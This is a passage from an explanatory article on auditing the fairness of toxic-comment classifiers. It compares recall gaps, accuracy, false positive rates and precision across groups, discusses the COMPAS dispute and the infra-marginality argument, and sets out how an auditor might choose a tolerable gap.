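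|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% and 50.0% | 19.1 points | 69.1% and 61.8% | 7.3 points |
| 3 | 6.7% and 2.3% | 4.4 points | 6.7% and 4.5% | 2.2 points |

When the two models have the same recall in A, the new one has the smaller gap in both rows. But if the site ran the old model at a threshold of 3 and the new one at 1, their gaps would be 4.4 and 7.3 points, and the new model would look less fair.

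Matching the share of comments flagged suits a site whose reviewers can handle a fixed number, and it doesn't require labels. Matching recall does require labels, but it is better if the site has promised a certain level of protection.

### Why accuracy is a poor companion

Many papers report accuracy next to the gap, which seems to guard against useless models. It does so badly when toxic comments are rare.

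| | Accuracy, all comments | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Balanced accuracy, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-recall model | 90.7% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 85.2% |
| Low-recall model | 85.3% | 80.6% | 90.0% | 52.1% |
| Flagging nothing | 85.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |

A reader who saw only an accuracy of 85.3% and a recall gap of 1 point would have little reason to suspect that the model misses 95% of the abuse. In group B, the model makes four correct flags and four wrong ones, so its accuracy is 90.0%, the same as if it had flagged nothing. This is higher than the high-recall model's accuracy in group A.

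The reason is in the formula. If p is the base rate,

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

Here 15% of comments are toxic, so losing all recall lowers accuracy by at most 15 points. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, it would lower accuracy by at most 1 point. A classifier with a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 6% would be 93.8% accurate there, while one that flags nothing would be 99% accurate.

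Balanced accuracy separates the low-recall model from the high-recall one much more clearly, because recall makes up half the score whatever the base rate. It still combines missed positives and false alarms, which harm different people, so it can't replace reporting recall and the false alarm rate separately.

### Equal recall, equal precision and the false positive rate

False positive rates need their own line in the printout because equalizing recall can make them differ between groups. Chouldechova's paper gives an identity that links them to recall, precision and the base rate.

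Take a group of N comments with base rate p, recall r and precision v. The classifier makes N × p × r correct flags. There are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every correct one, so

false positives = N × p × r × (1 − v)/v.

Dividing by the N × (1 − p) non-toxic comments gives the false positive rate:

f = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × r.

For the high-recall model in group A, that is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.08, the 8% in the table.

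If two groups have the same recall and the same precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives. Suppose precision is 70% in both groups and the base rates are 20% and 10%, as in the running example.

| Recall in both groups | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Difference (points) | Ratio |
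|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.6% | 3.8% | 4.8 | 2.25 |
| 5% | 0.54% | 0.24% | 0.3 | 2.25 |

Low recall also hides this conflict. At 80% recall, harmless comments about A are so much more likely to be removed that the site has to explain why. At 5% recall, the difference in false alarm rates is almost too small to notice, although a harmless comment about A is still 2.25 times as likely to be flagged.

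The site could instead equalize recall and false positive rates and let precision differ. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 6% in both groups, precision is 77% in A and 60% in B. Dividing both rates by 16 leaves both precisions unchanged, because precision depends only on the base rate and the ratio of the two rates. A gap in precision therefore doesn't shrink as recall falls, which is a good reason to report it.

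The identity explains a well-known dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Among the 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal recall, those base rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

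### When low recall is acceptable

A filter with low recall can be useful if its flags are nearly always right and moderators check everything else, because the site can then remove the worst comments at once. The low-recall model isn't precise enough for this, since 8 of its 22 flags are wrong. To be confident that precision is at least 95%, a site would need to see about 59 flags in a row without a mistake.

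For such a filter, the recall that matters is that of the filter and the moderators together. If the filter's recall is r and moderators catch a share h of the toxic comments it leaves, the combined recall is

r + (1 − r) × h.

If a filter catches 5% in A and 4% in B, and moderators catch 75% of the remainder in both groups, the combined recalls are 76.3% and 76.0%. If moderators instead catch 80% of the remainder in A and only 60% in B, perhaps because few of them know the slurs used against B, the combined recalls are 81% and 62%. An auditor can't predict this difference from the filter's 1-point gap, so they should check both the minimum recall and the gap for the whole system.

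Requiring a minimum recall also increases false flags. Moving from the low-recall model to the high-recall one catches 218 more toxic comments and wrongly flags 110 more harmless ones, about one false flag for every two extra catches. The ratio is often worse on real sites. If only 1% of comments about B were toxic, a classifier with the high-recall model's recall and false alarm rate for B would have a precision of 11%, or about eight false flags for every toxic comment caught. A minimum that makes sense on a test set with many toxic comments could therefore suppress many harmless comments on a live site.

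TensorFlow's guide recommends comparing recall mainly where a positive prediction is good for people, as in lending and admissions. It says the false positive rate is the more common choice in abuse detection because a flag often leads to a penalty. This risk of a penalty is a strong argument for a lower minimum recall if a flag deletes a comment automatically, but a much weaker one if a flag only sends the comment to a moderator.

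### Can a fair threshold produce unequal recall?

The 8-point gap in the high-recall model could arise without a fault. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that when groups differ in their distribution of risk, a decision maker who holds everyone to the same standard will usually produce unequal error rates.

Suppose a third classifier gives every comment an accurate probability of being toxic:

| Chance of being toxic | Comments about A | Toxic | Comments about B | Toxic |
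|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 90 | 72 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 70 | 28 |
| 0% | 700 | 0 | 840 | 0 |

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the site should flag comments with at least a 50% chance of being toxic. It then catches 160 of the 200 toxic comments about A and 72 of the 100 about B, so its recall is 80% for A and 72% for B, as in the running example. Recall differs even though the threshold is the same for everyone and the probabilities are correct.

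To raise B's recall to 80%, the site would have to flag 20 of the 70 comments about B that have a 40% chance of being toxic. That would catch 8 more toxic comments and wrongly flag 12 harmless ones. Comments about A with the same 40% chance would stay up, so someone who writes a borderline comment would risk having it flagged only if it were about B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call the underlying problem infra-marginality. How a site treats comments at the margin, close to the threshold, shows whether it applies the same standard to everyone. Recall averages over all toxic comments, including obvious ones far above the threshold, so it also reflects how many of each group's toxic comments are obvious.

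Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) published a much longer version under the same title, with an example from medicine. They estimated the diabetes risk of about 15,000 American adults and applied a recommended screening threshold of 1.5%. Among people without diabetes, the rule would screen 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans, so it violates equal false positive rates. Screening an equal share of each group would require thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, while some low-risk white Americans would be tested unnecessarily.

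Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal false positive rates or satisfies demographic parity. Swapping the labels, so that "not toxic" becomes the positive class, turns false positive rates into false negative rates, so the result also covers equal recall.

In the Broward County data used in the 2018 paper, predictions of violent reoffending were about equally good for Black and white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk people into larger and larger subgroups and gave everyone in a subgroup its average risk, while keeping the threshold at 25%. The false positive rates became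 equal when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. Hardt and colleagues had argued that equal error rates reward better prediction, but in this experiment making predictions worse equalized the false positive rates.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reports a similar result in simulated data. In one dataset, a constraint meant to equalize the share of flags that are wrong increased that share in both groups.

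### Replies to the risk-distribution argument

One reply is that the risk distribution depends on the classifier. A group's base rate fixes its average risk, but how far the probabilities spread towards 0 and 1 depends on the information the classifier uses. In the table above, 28% of the toxic comments about B are in the uncertain 40% row, compared with 20% of those about A. If better features let the classifier correctly assign an 80% probability of toxicity to 10 of the 70 uncertain comments about B, B's recall rises to 80% with no change in the threshold.

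Hardt and colleagues describe equal opportunity as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker. Under a single threshold, the classifier's uncertainty harms the people attacked in hard-to-classify comments, though only the developer can reduce that uncertainty. Corbett-Davies and Goel respond that designers often can do little to change the risk distribution, because policy fixes the outcome and the available data limit the features. Their argument is more convincing for defendants than for comments, since a developer can give the classifier the rest of the conversation or pay for more labelled examples about B.

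Another reply is that the two kinds of moderation error harm different people. A diabetes patient bears both the inconvenience of a needless test and the harm of a missed diagnosis, so there is one best threshold for each patient. In moderation, a false flag harms the writer and a miss harms the people attacked. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a single threshold assumes errors are equally harmful for everyone, and that differences in harm could justify different thresholds. If abuse of B did twice as much harm as a false flag, the site should flag comments about B at a probability of 33% or higher, which would include the whole 40% row.

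Unequal error rates can also do harm whatever their cause. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the maximum penalty to anyone rated high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between two groups by

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If a flag hides a comment for 24 hours, the high-recall model hides the average harmless comment about A for 1.92 hours and the average harmless comment about B for 1.44 hours. The writers lose this time even if the risk distributions explain the difference.

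The disagreement is partly about whether to take differences between groups as given. In a set of lecture slides, Foulds (2019) contrasts two views. On the infra-marginal view, groups simply differ in the attributes an algorithm uses, and the algorithm is biased only if its results are more unequal than the data suggest. On the intersectional view, these differences come from systematic disadvantages built into society. Someone who holds the second view has less reason to accept unequal results just because they match the data.

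Before choosing a side, an auditor can check whether the classifier's probabilities are accurate for both groups. If they are, comments with the same score should be toxic equally often whichever group they mention. If comments about B with a score of 0.4 turn out to be toxic 60% of the time, the classifier underrates abuse of B, and the single threshold is in effect higher for B. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues left race out of the diabetes model, a nominal threshold of 1.5% amounted to about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Passing this check doesn't settle the matter, because a classifier can give probabilities that are accurate on average without using information that would separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

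Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, largely side with Corbett-Davies and Goel. They conclude that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when representative data reflect real disparities. The exception they identify is when toxic comments look the same in both groups, and so do harmless ones. Any classifier that doesn't use group then has equal recall and equal false positive rates, even if base rates differ. For such a classifier to show a recall gap, the toxic comments must therefore differ in content between the groups.

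The exception rarely applies to comments sorted by the group they mention, because the mention is part of the text. Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about what causes the differences between groups and reweighting the test data so that the groups are similar in the relevant respects. Wang and Song's comparison of identical sentences has the same aim. A gap that remains after reweighting is harder to attribute to the mix of comments.

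### How large a gap to tolerate

TensorFlow's guide treats a gap as a possible sign of unfairness that should be judged by how people will use the model, but it gives no number for how large a gap is too large. It warns that differences based on small samples may be inaccurate. It also suggests comparing each group with the overall figure, which makes gaps look smaller. The high-recall model catches 77.3% of all toxic comments, so B's recall is 5.3 points below the overall figure but 8 points below A's.

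Google's course unit sets no tolerance or minimum recall either, and its worked examples satisfy equal opportunity with recalls of only 40% and 33%.

Researchers who want a numerical cutoff often borrow the four-fifths rule from employment. Hardt and colleagues cite a version for classifiers that compares rates of positive predictions and counts a ratio of 0.8 or less as a violation. Both toxicity models fail under this version, with ratios of 0.56 and 0.57. A perfect classifier would also fail, with a ratio of 0.50. If the same cutoff is applied to recall, the high-recall model passes and the low-recall model fails, because its ratio is exactly 0.80. Both would pass if only ratios below 0.80 counted as violations.

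There is little legal guidance on the choice. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates in tools that assess defendants before trial, but it did not pass. In EU law, as Grazioso and colleagues explain, a statistical disparity can create a presumption of discrimination, which the other side must rebut, but it isn't discrimination by itself. Courts decide whether the disadvantage is justified.

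A tolerance is easier to defend when it is stated as a number of missed comments. Suppose a site receives 50,000 toxic comments about B a year. With the high-recall model's 8-point gap, it misses 4,000 more of them than it would if B had A's recall. With the low-recall model's 1-point gap, it misses only 500 more, but it misses 48,000 in total. Reporting both numbers makes it hard to mistake the 1-point gap for good protection.

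Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that their criticism also applies to rules that allow a small difference, since the best threshold for each group may lie outside the permitted range. This is one reason to use a tolerance to decide when to investigate a model rather than whether it passes. Hardt and colleagues say that satisfying their criterion is not "conclusive proof of fairness" and that violating it does not prove unfairness. They intended it to help find concerns that need closer study by people who know the field.

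Audit results also go out of date. TensorFlow's guide advises repeating the evaluation throughout development and after launch, because new training data or a change in a system that feeds the model can alter the gap. The same changes can lower recall, so in each new audit, auditors should check that recall still meets the minimum before looking at the gap.
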